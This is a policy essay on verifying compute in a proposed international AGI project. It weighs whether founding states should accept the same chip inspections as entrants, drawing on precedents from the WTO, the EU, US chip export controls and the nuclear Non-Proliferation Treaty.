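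Whether inspectors need to be able to detect 500 missing chips depends on the FLOP threshold. Completing 10^27 FLOP in a year takes about 79,000 chips. That is 0.8% of the founder's stock, and about 380 random checks would have a 95% chance of detecting a shortfall that large. The entrant has fewer than 79,000 chips and would need about 19 months even if it used its entire declared stock. At a high threshold, sampling the founder adequately therefore takes only slightly more checks than sampling the entrant. At the 10^24 FLOP where Scher and colleagues would ban training, 500 chips could finish a run in about 58 days, and the 60,000 checks needed to detect their absence start to look necessary. Lowering the threshold therefore adds far more work to checking founders than to checking a small entrant.

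These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a missing chip. If a replica fooled them half the time, they would need about 600 checks instead of 300 to find a 1% shortfall. Honest errors would also make cheating harder to detect. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate the founder would replace 45,000 chips a year, nearly as many as the entrant owns, and the entrant would replace 225. A founder that was slow to update its records could have thousands of discrepancies without cheating, and could hide a real shortfall among them.

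Accounting for compute would burden founders more than counting chips would. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take only about 0.8% of the founder's chip time for a year, so to rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of what 10 million chips did. Scher and Thiergart already consider the methods for this difficult to make robust against a determined state. The entrant's declared chips could not finish such a run in a year, so inspectors would not need to examine how those chips were used to rule one out. If the checks are meant to find large hidden runs, inspecting only the entrant would leave out the founder, whose declared chips could carry one out.

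### Chips that are not on any list

Sampling declared chips does not reveal undeclared ones. Inspectors could find all 10 million of the founder's declared chips in the right racks while another 100,000 ran in an undeclared building.

Satellites are the obvious way to look for such a building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mostly because of their unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin, because it comes from a single open-source study whose classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

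One site with 10,000 chips isn't much of a threat, since it would need almost eight years to complete a training run at Forethought's limit. Eight such sites working together could do it in about a year, and advances in distributed training are making this easier. A state could also try to hide bigger data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they expect one at the top of that range to be hard to hide.

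Founders would be better at this search than entrants. Anyone with access to satellite images can study a founder's buildings, but getting electricity records requires help from local utilities, and flying aircraft overhead requires permission. An extra hall of chips inside an enormous declared data centre would not look unusual from above, and founders have more such data centres. They also have more powerful intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six layers of verification, but note that third parties have more trouble verifying what it finds. Kenya, for example, would learn little if the United States reported that its own intelligence agencies had found nothing suspicious in America.

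Whistleblowers could help make the checks more equal for founders and entrants, because a company can hide its chips from a satellite more easily than from the people who maintain them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Entrants would benefit only if founders let their own citizens report to the technical secretariat and protected those who did.

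### How much a one-sided regime would cover

According to the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, which leaves about 5% for everyone else. If the founders checked only new members, the checks would cover at most 25% of that capacity, even if every other country joined. Coverage under Forethought's plan would be lower, because its founders include Germany and the Netherlands, which hold some of the EU's share, and countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom, which hold some of the last 5%. If China didn't join, coverage would fall below 10%. Inspecting the United States alone would cover three times as much capacity as inspecting all other countries combined.

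These shares are approximate. Abecassis and colleagues use Epoch AI's data on clusters of chips, and count about 1.4 million H100 equivalents across the United States, China and the rest of the G7. Koopmanschap and Barten give a worldwide total of 20.2 million chips, also from Epoch AI. The two counts use different units and dates, but the gap is wide enough to suggest the cluster data leave out most of the world's chips. The United States might have a smaller share of the missing chips than of those counted. But even if it had only half of the world's capacity, checks on new members alone would miss at least half.

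Verifying only the entrants' chips would leave most founders guessing about the largest stock, which is in the United States. Canada and Japan, for example, would learn nothing about American chips from inspections in India. Founders might reply that they are worried about the entrants' chips and already know about their own, but each government may know roughly what it has at home without knowing what the other founders have.

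### What works now

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Less than a year to set up | States can leave chips out |
| Visits to count chips | Usable now | Labour-intensive, with gaps between visits |
| Satellite searches | Usable now for sites above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start with little preparation | Loyal accomplices |
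| Location signals from chips | Early prototype, with Nvidia developing a product | Faked delays and stolen keys |
| Limits on communication between chips | Existing equipment with minor changes | May restrict permitted uses |
| Rerunning declared work | Needs data centres that both sides trust | Requires access to code |
| Sensors and network taps | Still in development | Operators can probably get round current designs |
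| On-chip monitoring of use | Still in development | May require new chips |

Specialists disagree most about location signals. Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could introduce them in about a year, whereas Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that secure versions were at least two years away. Avellar and Grunewald want to hinder smugglers, and a method can do that without being impossible to evade. Scher and Thiergart assume a government that holds the chips and is willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they suspect that current chips would not withstand its efforts. The more pessimistic assumption is the right one for checks between founders and entrants.

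Physical inspection is much less disputed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes it as "currently deployable", and Scher and Thiergart stress that such access can often make up for missing technology. If a joint AGI project began in the next year or two, its members would therefore have to rely heavily on inspectors and cameras inside one another's data centres. Founders would find it much easier to accept devices that confirm compliance while revealing almost nothing else, but those still need years of work.

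## Whether entrants would accept one-sided checks

A joint AGI project would at first need inspectors and cameras, which a host cannot easily ignore. If the founders checked only new members, an entrant would let the inspectors and cameras into its data centres and give up some secrets and some control over its territory. It would still be unable to tell whether a founder was training a second model at home, and other governments would see that it had accepted a lower rank. The argument for reciprocity is that many states would stay out rather than join on these terms.

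Each step of this argument holds much better for some states than for others. An entrant that trains nothing near the frontier and rents out most of its chips would reveal few secrets beyond its customers' names. China would lose a great deal, because inspectors would need access to its chip factories and perhaps to the code of models that compete with American ones.

Governments also differ in how much they mind foreign officials on their soil. West Germany and Japan objected to nuclear inspections that nuclear-armed states did not face, whereas Singapore offered in November 2026 to help American officials check how companies there use AI chips. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the issue for Singapore was less the volume of trade than its reputation as a trusted hub. A government with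 that concern might welcome inspection, because a clean report could improve its standing.

An entrant's most serious complaint is that it could not catch a founder cheating, but how much this matters depends on what the entrant has given up. If the United States secretly trained a dangerous model, Kenya would be about as badly off inside the project as outside it, while China would be far worse off inside if it had stopped its own largest training runs to join.

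### An illustrative condition for joining

A simple inequality shows how these considerations interact. An entrant joins if

b − c − qL > o

where b is the benefit of membership, c is the cost of being checked, q is the chance that a founder breaks the rules, L is the entrant's loss if that happens, and o is the value of staying out. The numbers below are purely illustrative.

Let b = 10, c = 2 and L = 20. If nobody checks the founders, the entrant might put the chance of a breach at 0.3, which makes joining worth 10 − 2 − 6 = 2. If reliable checks on the founders reduced that chance to 0.1, joining would be worth 6.

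| Value of staying out (o) | Founders unchecked (joining is worth 2) | Founders checked (joining is worth 6) | Effect of reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joins | Joins | None |
| 4 | Stays out | Joins | Gains a member |
| 7 | Stays out | Stays out | None |

With these numbers, reciprocity would add only the states for which staying out is worth between 2 and 6. States that value staying out at less than 2 would join anyway, and those that value it at more than 6 would stay out regardless. The number of members founders would gain from reciprocity therefore depends on how many states fall between 2 and 6, and general evidence that states dislike inequality doesn't establish that number.

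Checks on founders can deter a breach, which lowers q, and can reveal one early enough for the entrant to leave and restart its own programme, which lowers L. Nominal reciprocity, such as a founder inspecting itself, does neither, so a sensible entrant would still put q at 0.3.

The condition can also overstate the case for reciprocity, because a breach may hurt outsiders too. Suppose staying out is worth 4 if the founders behave, but a breach lowers the payoff by 20 for outsiders and members alike. Staying out is then worth −2 when q is 0.3 and 2 when q is 0.1. Joining is better by 4 in both cases, so checks on founders don't affect the decision to join. They affect it to the extent that membership makes a state more vulnerable to a breach, usually because the state has given up its own programme.

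### Paying entrants instead

If an entrant values joining at 2 and staying out at 4, founders could persuade it to join with a payment worth more than 2, such as money, extra chips or a larger share of the profits. They would then not need to accept the same checks to recruit that entrant, and founders with valuable secrets might prefer to pay.

The form of payment matters because a share of the project's future profits could become worthless if a founder broke the agreement and kept the technology. If the entrant had a 0.3 chance of losing the whole share, the promised share would have to be worth almost 2.9 to have an expected value of 2. Chips the entrant has already installed, or money it has already spent, would hold their value better.

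Payments stop working when the possible loss is very large. If L were 200 instead of 20, joining without checks on founders would be worth −52, and the entrant would want a payment of more than 56 to join. Even if the chance of a breach were cut to 0.1, joining would still be worth −12. The chance would have to fall below 0.02 for the entrant to join without payment. A state that believes a founder could use AGI to dominate everyone else may see its possible loss in roughly these terms, in which case neither money nor a few inspections would persuade it to join.

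Governments already trade money for easier terms when the stakes are smaller. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, has approved the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and certain companies to receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence. In return, the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American infrastructure. Rich entrants to a joint project might likewise use their bargaining power to win exemptions for themselves and leave the founders unchecked.

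### When founders can make staying out worse

The value of staying out also depends on what the founders do. *Ruling the World* (2000), by the political scientist Lloyd Gruber, argues that states may join an international institution even when membership does not make them better off than before. A group of powerful states can sometimes go ahead without the others and thereby end the status quo that the others would have preferred. The states left outside then join because exclusion would be worse still. Gruber calls this ability to proceed without the others "go-it-alone power".

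One of his main cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. He argues that Mexico would have preferred the situation before Canada and the United States agreed to free trade in the late 1980s. That agreement put Mexican exporters at risk of losing sales in their most important market, so Mexico sought its own deal.

Suppose an entrant's situation is worth 5 before a joint AGI project exists. The founders then set up the project and restrict chip sales to outsiders, which reduces the value of staying out to 1. The entrant joins on one-sided terms worth 2. It has joined voluntarily in the legal sense, but it is 3 worse off than if the project had never existed. Founders would therefore be mistaken to cite its signature as evidence that the terms are good.

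Founders with most of the world's AI chips and much of the supply chain could probably pressure many states into joining despite one-sided checks. Forethought's draft applies only some of this pressure. It cuts off AI-related trade with countries that lose good standing, but the benefits it offers other outsiders give them less reason to join.

Gruber's argument applies less to a state that can supply itself. It is also better at explaining why states sign an agreement than what they do afterwards. An entrant that joined only because exclusion was worse, and still distrusts the founders, has a strong motive to keep a secret programme as insurance. Founders who rely on pressure to bring states in may therefore need more intrusive inspections than founders who offer terms entrants like.

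### Where else entrants could go in 2026

Entrants could join another organization instead, although none yet offers what a joint AGI project would. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian members.

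The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that he described WAICO as a natural development of a governance initiative Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. This gives the organisation some standing beyond China's usual partners.

WAICO's stated aims are to promote international cooperation and governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. They do not include a joint training run, so WAICO competes with an AGI project for governments' loyalty more than for their chips. The day after the signing, Xi announced help for developing countries. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) described it as 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, whereas MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported 5,000 research projects plus training. Either is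 worth much less than access to frontier chips.

Xi also opposed placing one country's security above that of others, InfoCom reported. That message may appeal more to states that resent one-sided terms, and China could use it against a coalition whose founders exempted themselves from inspection. China could do so without accepting inspections itself, because WAICO does not ask it to.

Chinese technology probably does more than WAICO to raise the value of staying out. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has released Kimi K3, an open model that other countries can run themselves. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East ranked it level with the top American models, but the scores Artificial Analysis published in September placed it below them. Still, a government that mainly wants good AI for its hospitals and ministries may not need the best model.

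Southeast Asian governments are trying to keep both options open. At November's summits in Manila, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to facilitate American checks on chips. In the same interview, he said that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had agreed to make 2027 a year of AI cooperation with China, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. Indonesia and Brazil helped found WAICO and also buy American chips. For such countries, WAICO is a supplement, and it would keep them out of a joint AGI project only if the founders made them choose between the two.

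### China's special review at the World Trade Organization

States have accepted checks before that applied only to new members. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, after 15 years of negotiations. In section 18 of its accession protocol, it accepted a Transitional Review Mechanism that applied to no other member.

Sixteen WTO councils and committees had to review how China was carrying out its commitments in their areas, from agriculture to financial services. China had to supply specified information before each review. The councils and committees reported to the General Council, which could make recommendations. The reviews were to take place every year for eight years, with a final one in the tenth year or earlier. China could use them to raise issues about certain commitments that other members had made in the protocol, but no other member had to undergo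 an equivalent review.

The regime was less one-sided than it looks in isolation, because every WTO member already faced periodic Trade Policy Reviews. The largest traders, including the United States and the EU, were reviewed every two years. China faced this common review and an additional one. A joint AGI project that checked only entrants would have no comparable review that applies to every member.

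The condition above easily explains why China accepted. Membership secured access to foreign markets, and outside the WTO, China's normal trading status with the United States came up for renewal every year. The special reviews were also temporary. China accepted them along with other unfavourable terms, such as a special safeguard that for 12 years let members restrict surges of Chinese imports.

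China cooperated much less fully. It regarded the mechanism as discriminatory and interpreted its duties narrowly. It sent delegations and answered many questions orally, but the US Trade Representative complained in annual reports to Congress that China would not reply to members in writing. The committees generally reported what members had said without reaching a verdict. China had met the formal requirement, but the other members got less evidence than they had hoped for.

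China conceded more under the WTO's ordinary dispute procedure, which is open to all members on the same terms, than under the special review. In 2004 the United States used the ordinary procedure to challenge Chinese tax rebates that favoured domestic semiconductors, and the two governments settled within four months. China had already joined other members in a successful case against American steel tariffs, so it had seen the procedure work in its favour. Equal treatment may explain only part of the difference, since losing a dispute can lead to trade sanctions, while the special review carried no penalty.

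Staff at an inspected data centre have many more opportunities to be unhelpful than a trade delegation does. They could hand over logs late or interpret every request for records as narrowly as possible, without ever refusing an inspection. If one-sided terms made entrants cooperate this grudgingly, founders would get rather poor evidence about the entrants' chips, even though the entrants had signed the agreement.

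### Bulgaria and Romania in the European Union

The EU went further with Bulgaria and Romania. In December 2006, a few weeks before they joined, the European Commission created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism through two decisions (2006/928/EC for Romania and 2006/929/EC for Bulgaria). Romania had to meet four benchmarks on judicial reform and corruption, and Bulgaria had to meet six, which also covered organised crime. Both had to report on their progress, and the Commission published regular assessments.

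No older member faced these benchmarks, but both governments accepted them because the benefits of EU membership far outweighed the embarrassment. In the first three years, the Commission could also have used safeguard clauses, for example to limit other members' recognition of the new members' court judgments, but it never did.

Real cooperation followed for a while, especially in Romania, where the courts jailed a former prime minister for corruption in 2012. But it depended heavily on who was in power. In early 2017 a new Romanian government tried to decriminalise some official misconduct by emergency decree, and gave up after mass protests. The Commission reported in 2018 that Romania had reversed its earlier progress. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice had to rule that the benchmarks were legally binding on Romania, and Romania's Constitutional Court soon disputed what this meant for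 Romanian judges.

The mechanism was meant to be transitional, but the Commission closed it only in September 2023, more than 16 years after the two countries joined. Other member states cited insufficient progress under it as a reason to keep them out of the Schengen area, which has no routine border checks, although the decisions contained no such link. An entrant to a joint AGI project should therefore want an end date in the treaty, as China had at the WTO.

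Meanwhile, some of the EU's most serious disputes about judicial independence arose in countries that the mechanism did not cover. The EU had assumed that the problem lay with its newest members, but in 2017 and 2018 its institutions opened proceedings against Poland and Hungary, which had joined in 2004, over the risk of a serious breach of the Union's values.

In 2020 the Commission began publishing an annual Rule of Law Report on every member state, including founders such as France and Germany. It examines courts, anti-corruption measures, media freedom and other checks on government. After the Commission closed the special mechanism for Bulgaria and Romania, it continued to monitor both countries through these reports, which require less of each member than the old benchmarks required of those two. Founders of a joint AGI project might likewise extend their checks to themselves by making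 them lighter for everyone. That would remove much of the insult of being singled out, but it could leave too little evidence to rule out a hidden training run.

### What buyers of American AI chips have accepted

American export controls on AI chips are closer to the checks that entrants would face than trade commitments or court reforms are. The United States tightened these controls in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an interim final rule, in force since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule already binds companies, although BIS will take public comments until 19 January 2027.

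The rule also covers data centres elsewhere. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which would need more than a century to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP. The US therefore checks foreign customers at a scale far below the limit in Forethought's draft.

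Exporters now have to investigate their buyers as well. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects them to keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

American companies get easier terms even when they operate in the same foreign country as their competitors. The new licence requirement for the five countries excludes qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the exclusion comes with monthly reporting. A Malaysian company could need a licence for chips that an American competitor could install in Malaysia without one. The buyer's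 government gets no matching right to know what American data centres do in the United States.

Singapore nonetheless cooperated quickly. Wong said that his government knew exactly how data centres in Singapore were using advanced chips and that it could facilitate American checks, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Singapore had already allowed BIS to carry out an on-site check in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of helping Chinese customers get around the controls. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centre operators should comply with the new rule, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, which cites Reuters.

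Both governments had good reasons. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reported that when BIS decides on licences for the five countries, it will consider how well each one controls exports and works with American enforcement. A country that wants chips therefore has a reason to cooperate. But Wong said in The Standard's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026) that Singapore would not enforce other countries' export controls for them. It preferred to let the Americans do their own checking.

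The arrangement has already disappointed both sides. On 23 November, 17 months after the on-site check, the Commerce Department moved to blacklist Megaspeed and six related companies, so the visit evidently had not settled Washington's doubts. Singapore had let American inspectors in, but it could not get everything it wanted to know about Megaspeed, which is based there. On 24 November, Wong said that Singapore had asked the United States for information to help its own investigation, and that "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

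Singapore's behaviour is good evidence that some states will accept the burden of inspection (c) for the benefit of American chips (b). It gives little evidence about qL, the expected loss from a founder's breach, because the United States has not promised chip buyers that it will limit its own training, and buyers have not given up their own AI programmes in return for such a promise. Entrants to a joint AGI project would have to give up more than chip buyers do and place more trust in the founders.

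Buyers have also pushed back. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licences. American partners and allies protested, as did the industry, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The protests may have contributed to that decision, but a BIS spokesperson gave other reasons, calling the rule too complex, too bureaucratic and bad for American innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*.

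Location checks are still mostly voluntary. The Chip Security Act was still a bill around the start of December 2026, and several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip proposals to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia has said it will require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology. Foreign operators may therefore face location checks as a condition of sale before Congress makes them law.

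China has responded very differently from Singapore. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on selling certain chips to China, but its conditions included customer screening by the Chinese recipient. By August, Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was close to zero. American restrictions and Chinese reluctance both contributed, so the low revenue doesn't clearly show whether China would accept such conditions.

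China's foreign ministry condemned the November rule as economic coercion and promised to defend the country's interests, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. China has less to lose by objecting than Singapore does. At July's conference in Shanghai, Huawei presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links many of its own chips into one system for training large models. If checks on founders would change any major entrant's decision, it would probably be China's, but China's alternatives may already be good enough that it would stay out either way.

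## The nuclear precedent: inspected states and exempt states

By promising never to build nuclear weapons, the states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without them gave up far more than buyers of American chips have. Article III also required them to let the IAEA check all their peaceful nuclear activities, to make sure no material went into bombs. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It did not require inspections in the nuclear-weapon states, which it defined as those that had tested a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

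### What West Germany, Japan and Italy objected to

Some of the strongest objections to these inspections, which the IAEA calls safeguards, came from American allies with growing nuclear industries. Their companies would have to keep extra records, interrupt work for inspectors and open their plants to foreigners, while competitors in the weapon states would not. West German and Japanese companies also feared industrial espionage, because an inspector from a rival country might take home what he learned about a new reactor or enrichment process.

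The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recorded much of the argument in an internal history, since declassified (U.S. Department of State, 2018). In September 1967 the Soviet Union proposed a text that applied inspections to nuclear facilities as well as to the material inside them. Japan's ambassador in Geneva replied that Japanese industry already disliked the IAEA's rules and feared that Moscow could use the new text to demand inspection of every facility. He thought checking the flow of material would be enough. An inspector who only measures the uranium entering and leaving a plant needs to see much less of how the plant works.

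Italy's complaint was partly about France. A senior Italian diplomat, Roberto Gaja, said that his country's constitution did not allow treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. He worried that France, which did not intend to sign, would escape controls and draw nuclear investment away from its neighbours. The American official he was speaking to doubted that investors would move for that reason.

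Governments also disagreed about who should do the inspecting. Italy, West Germany, France and the Benelux countries belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which had its own inspectors. West Germany and Italy wanted the IAEA to verify Euratom's work instead of replacing it. Soviet negotiators dismissed Euratom's checks as "self-inspection". New members of an AGI project could make the same objection if a founder inspected its own data centres.

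Canada had called the inspections discriminatory too, but it accepted that the Soviet Union would never agree to host them. It was willing to reconsider if the United States and Britain publicly promised to accept safeguards on their own peaceful nuclear activities.

### The offers of December 1967

On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance", once safeguards applied under the treaty. *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, reported that this would open more than 80 reactors to inspection and leave out only six, all in military establishments. Britain's disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, made a similar offer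 two days later, but the Soviet Union did not.

The offer was meant to make the treaty acceptable to the states that would have to live under inspection. A West German company would have to show inspectors as much as before, but the offer promised that its American competitors would have to show as much too. It therefore aimed to equalize the burden of inspection and had little to do with giving states equal assurance. The West German government already knew that the United States was making nuclear weapons, and it could not have learned whether this was so from the inspection of a power station in Illinois.

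Allied leaders reacted warmly. Italy's president welcomed the speech at once, Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger of West Germany wrote Johnson a cordial letter, and his foreign minister, Willy Brandt, called the offer "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". But at a NATO meeting on 6 December, four days after the speech, West Germany still wanted an assurance that safeguards would be "reciprocal and non-discriminatory", and Italy had reservations about all three versions of Article III then under discussion. The allies had probably taken the offer into account before Johnson announced it. According to the history released by the U.S. Department of State, West Germany's ambassador to NATO had already said in September that the Anglo-American offer made the American draft less discriminatory.

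With NATO still divided, State Department official Philip Farley proposed replacing Article III with a provision that merely encouraged safeguards. He argued that inspectors would see only declared facilities and so would add little assurance. He also thought it odd that the two superpowers were holding up the treaty over inspections that neither needed for its own security.

ACDA replied that the non-nuclear states needed inspections because each wanted to know what its rivals were doing. Egypt, for example, would remain suspicious of Israel unless somebody inspected Israeli facilities. The inspected states were therefore supposed to gain evidence about one another, which would offset much of the inequality. ACDA also expected that inspections elsewhere would put pressure on the Soviet Union to accept some itself. The Soviet Union agreed to inspections on narrow terms in 1985.

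### What the five agreements cover

All five weapon states eventually signed voluntary offer agreements with the IAEA. France and China did so before they joined the NPT in 1992.

| State | Agreement in force | What the government offers | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024 | Extra access under its Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1978 | Civil facilities, with national security exceptions | 3 | Limited |
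| United States | 1980 | Civil facilities, with national security exceptions | 1 | Similar to that in non-nuclear states, with a national security exclusion |
| France | 1981 | What it designates | 3 | Limited |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1985 | What it designates | 1 | None |
| China | 1989 | What it designates | 2 | None |

(Britain replaced its original agreement when it left Euratom. The Additional Protocol is a later and more demanding agreement.)

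On paper, the American and British agreements offer roughly what Johnson promised. The other three governments offer only the facilities or material they choose to put forward. All five governments decide what is eligible, and the IAEA then selects where to inspect. They can also withdraw material from safeguards, whereas a non-nuclear state may not withdraw material to make weapons. The nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs points out in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) that none of the agreements gives the IAEA anything close to the access it has in non-nuclear states.

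The IAEA has also left most of the offered facilities uninspected. The table's figures for 2024, which come from Hiroshima Prefecture's annual nuclear report (2026), add up to just ten inspected facilities. The only American one was a storage facility. France had 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection, and the agency selected three of them, made ten visits and spent 61 person-days there. Britain's nuclear regulator reported 37 IAEA inspections for the year.

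The IAEA checked more than 1,300 facilities worldwide in 2024, so the ten were less than 1% of the total. The five weapon states have well over half of the world's power reactors, but only one, in China, was on the list. The agency can inspect on a large scale. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

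Hibbs's main explanation is money. Inspecting one more facility in a weapon state costs as much as it does elsewhere, but usually reveals little or nothing about proliferation, because the state may lawfully make weapons at another site. In the 1990s the IAEA calculated that covering all civil nuclear activities in the weapon states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget. A 1996 estimate by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which also included India, Pakistan and Israel, came to 35,000 person-days of inspection a year at about 875 locations, compared with 8,200 person-days for the IAEA's existing work.

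Under Mohamed ElBaradei, its director general until 2009, the IAEA therefore took on extra inspections in weapon states only if they had a specific benefit or a member state would pay for them. Some of the existing inspections began with commercial deals. Russia, for instance, made IAEA safeguards a condition of supplying an enrichment plant to China.

Limited budgets kept down the number of inspections in the weapon states without those states having to turn inspectors away. Founders of a joint AGI project could likewise open hundreds of data centres to inspection on paper but give the technical secretariat only enough staff to visit three. An entrant would therefore do well to read the budget as carefully as the treaty.

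The few inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states support only a modest conclusion. For both 2024 and 2025, the IAEA found that safeguarded material in "selected facilities" in those states had stayed in peaceful activities or had left safeguards in ways the agreements allow. For 75 non-nuclear states, it concluded that all their nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 2025.

### The American national security exclusion

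In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, under which states declare more of their nuclear work and inspectors can visit more places, sometimes at a few hours' notice. Each of the five weapon states has its own version. The United States was the first of them to accept access provisions similar to those for non-nuclear states, as Hiroshima Prefecture notes.

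The American protocol, in force since January 2009, contains a national security exclusion. The protocol does not apply where it would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance" to the United States, or to locations or information associated with them. The American government alone decides when the exclusion applies. It can also admit inspectors under managed access, which limits what they see. Non-nuclear states can use managed access too, but they must still let the IAEA do what it needs to do, and they have no comparable right to keep inspectors out on security grounds.

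The crucial phrase comes almost unchanged from Johnson's speech 41 years earlier. Other states lose very little by it in the nuclear case, because it mostly protects places where the United States may lawfully work on weapons.

### Whether the offers worked

The most direct evidence that they did comes from Canada, which said it would reconsider its objection if the two governments made the offer. They made it, and Canada ratified the treaty in January 1969.

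West Germany and Japan took much longer. The West German government was still undecided in the months after the negotiations ended, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents. It signed the treaty in November 1969, a few weeks after Brandt became chancellor. He wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet government cared a great deal about a West German signature. West Germany ratified in May 1975, together with Italy and the Benelux countries. Japan signed in February 1970 and ratified in June 1976.

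Britain's voluntary offer agreement took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980, so West Germany and Japan ratified before the IAEA could apply safeguards under either. If the offers influenced their decisions, they did so as promises that had not yet taken effect.

While they held back, both governments obtained changes to the inspections they would face themselves. A new model agreement, which the IAEA's board approved in 1971, concentrated routine inspections on the flow of nuclear material at agreed "strategic points", much as Japan had wanted. In 1973 the IAEA agreed with Euratom that it could use Euratom's own checks. Japan then sought equally good terms and received assurances of them before it ratified. These concessions reduced the burden of inspection on the inspected states, whereas Johnson's offer only increased the burden on their competitors. Japan's demand also shows that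 a state may care as much about how its terms compare with those of other inspected states as about the exemption of some states from inspection.

Security mattered at least as much. Both countries relied on the United States for protection. West German officials wanted to be sure that the treaty would leave NATO's nuclear arrangements intact, including the plan to give West German forces access to American weapons in a war. ACDA thought that most of the difficulties with allies came from the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons and its indefinite duration, rather than from Article III. Washington gave way on duration, and the final treaty set an initial term of 25 years. Kiesinger's letter thanking Johnson mentioned both that change and the inspection offer.

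Hibbs concludes that political and economic realities compromised Johnson's hopes for universality and equity. He is plainly right about equity, since ten facilities fall far short of "all nuclear activities", even excluding military ones. The obvious reply is that the offers only had to persuade other states to join the treaty, and nearly all did. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

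The reply is fair but weaker than it seems. Most of the states that joined had no nuclear industry to protect and gained a promise that their neighbours would not build bombs, so they might well have joined without any American offer. For the few industrial states that cared about unequal inspection, the offers were one concession among several. The offers probably made ratification easier to defend at home, but it is much harder to show that West Germany or Japan would have stayed out without them.

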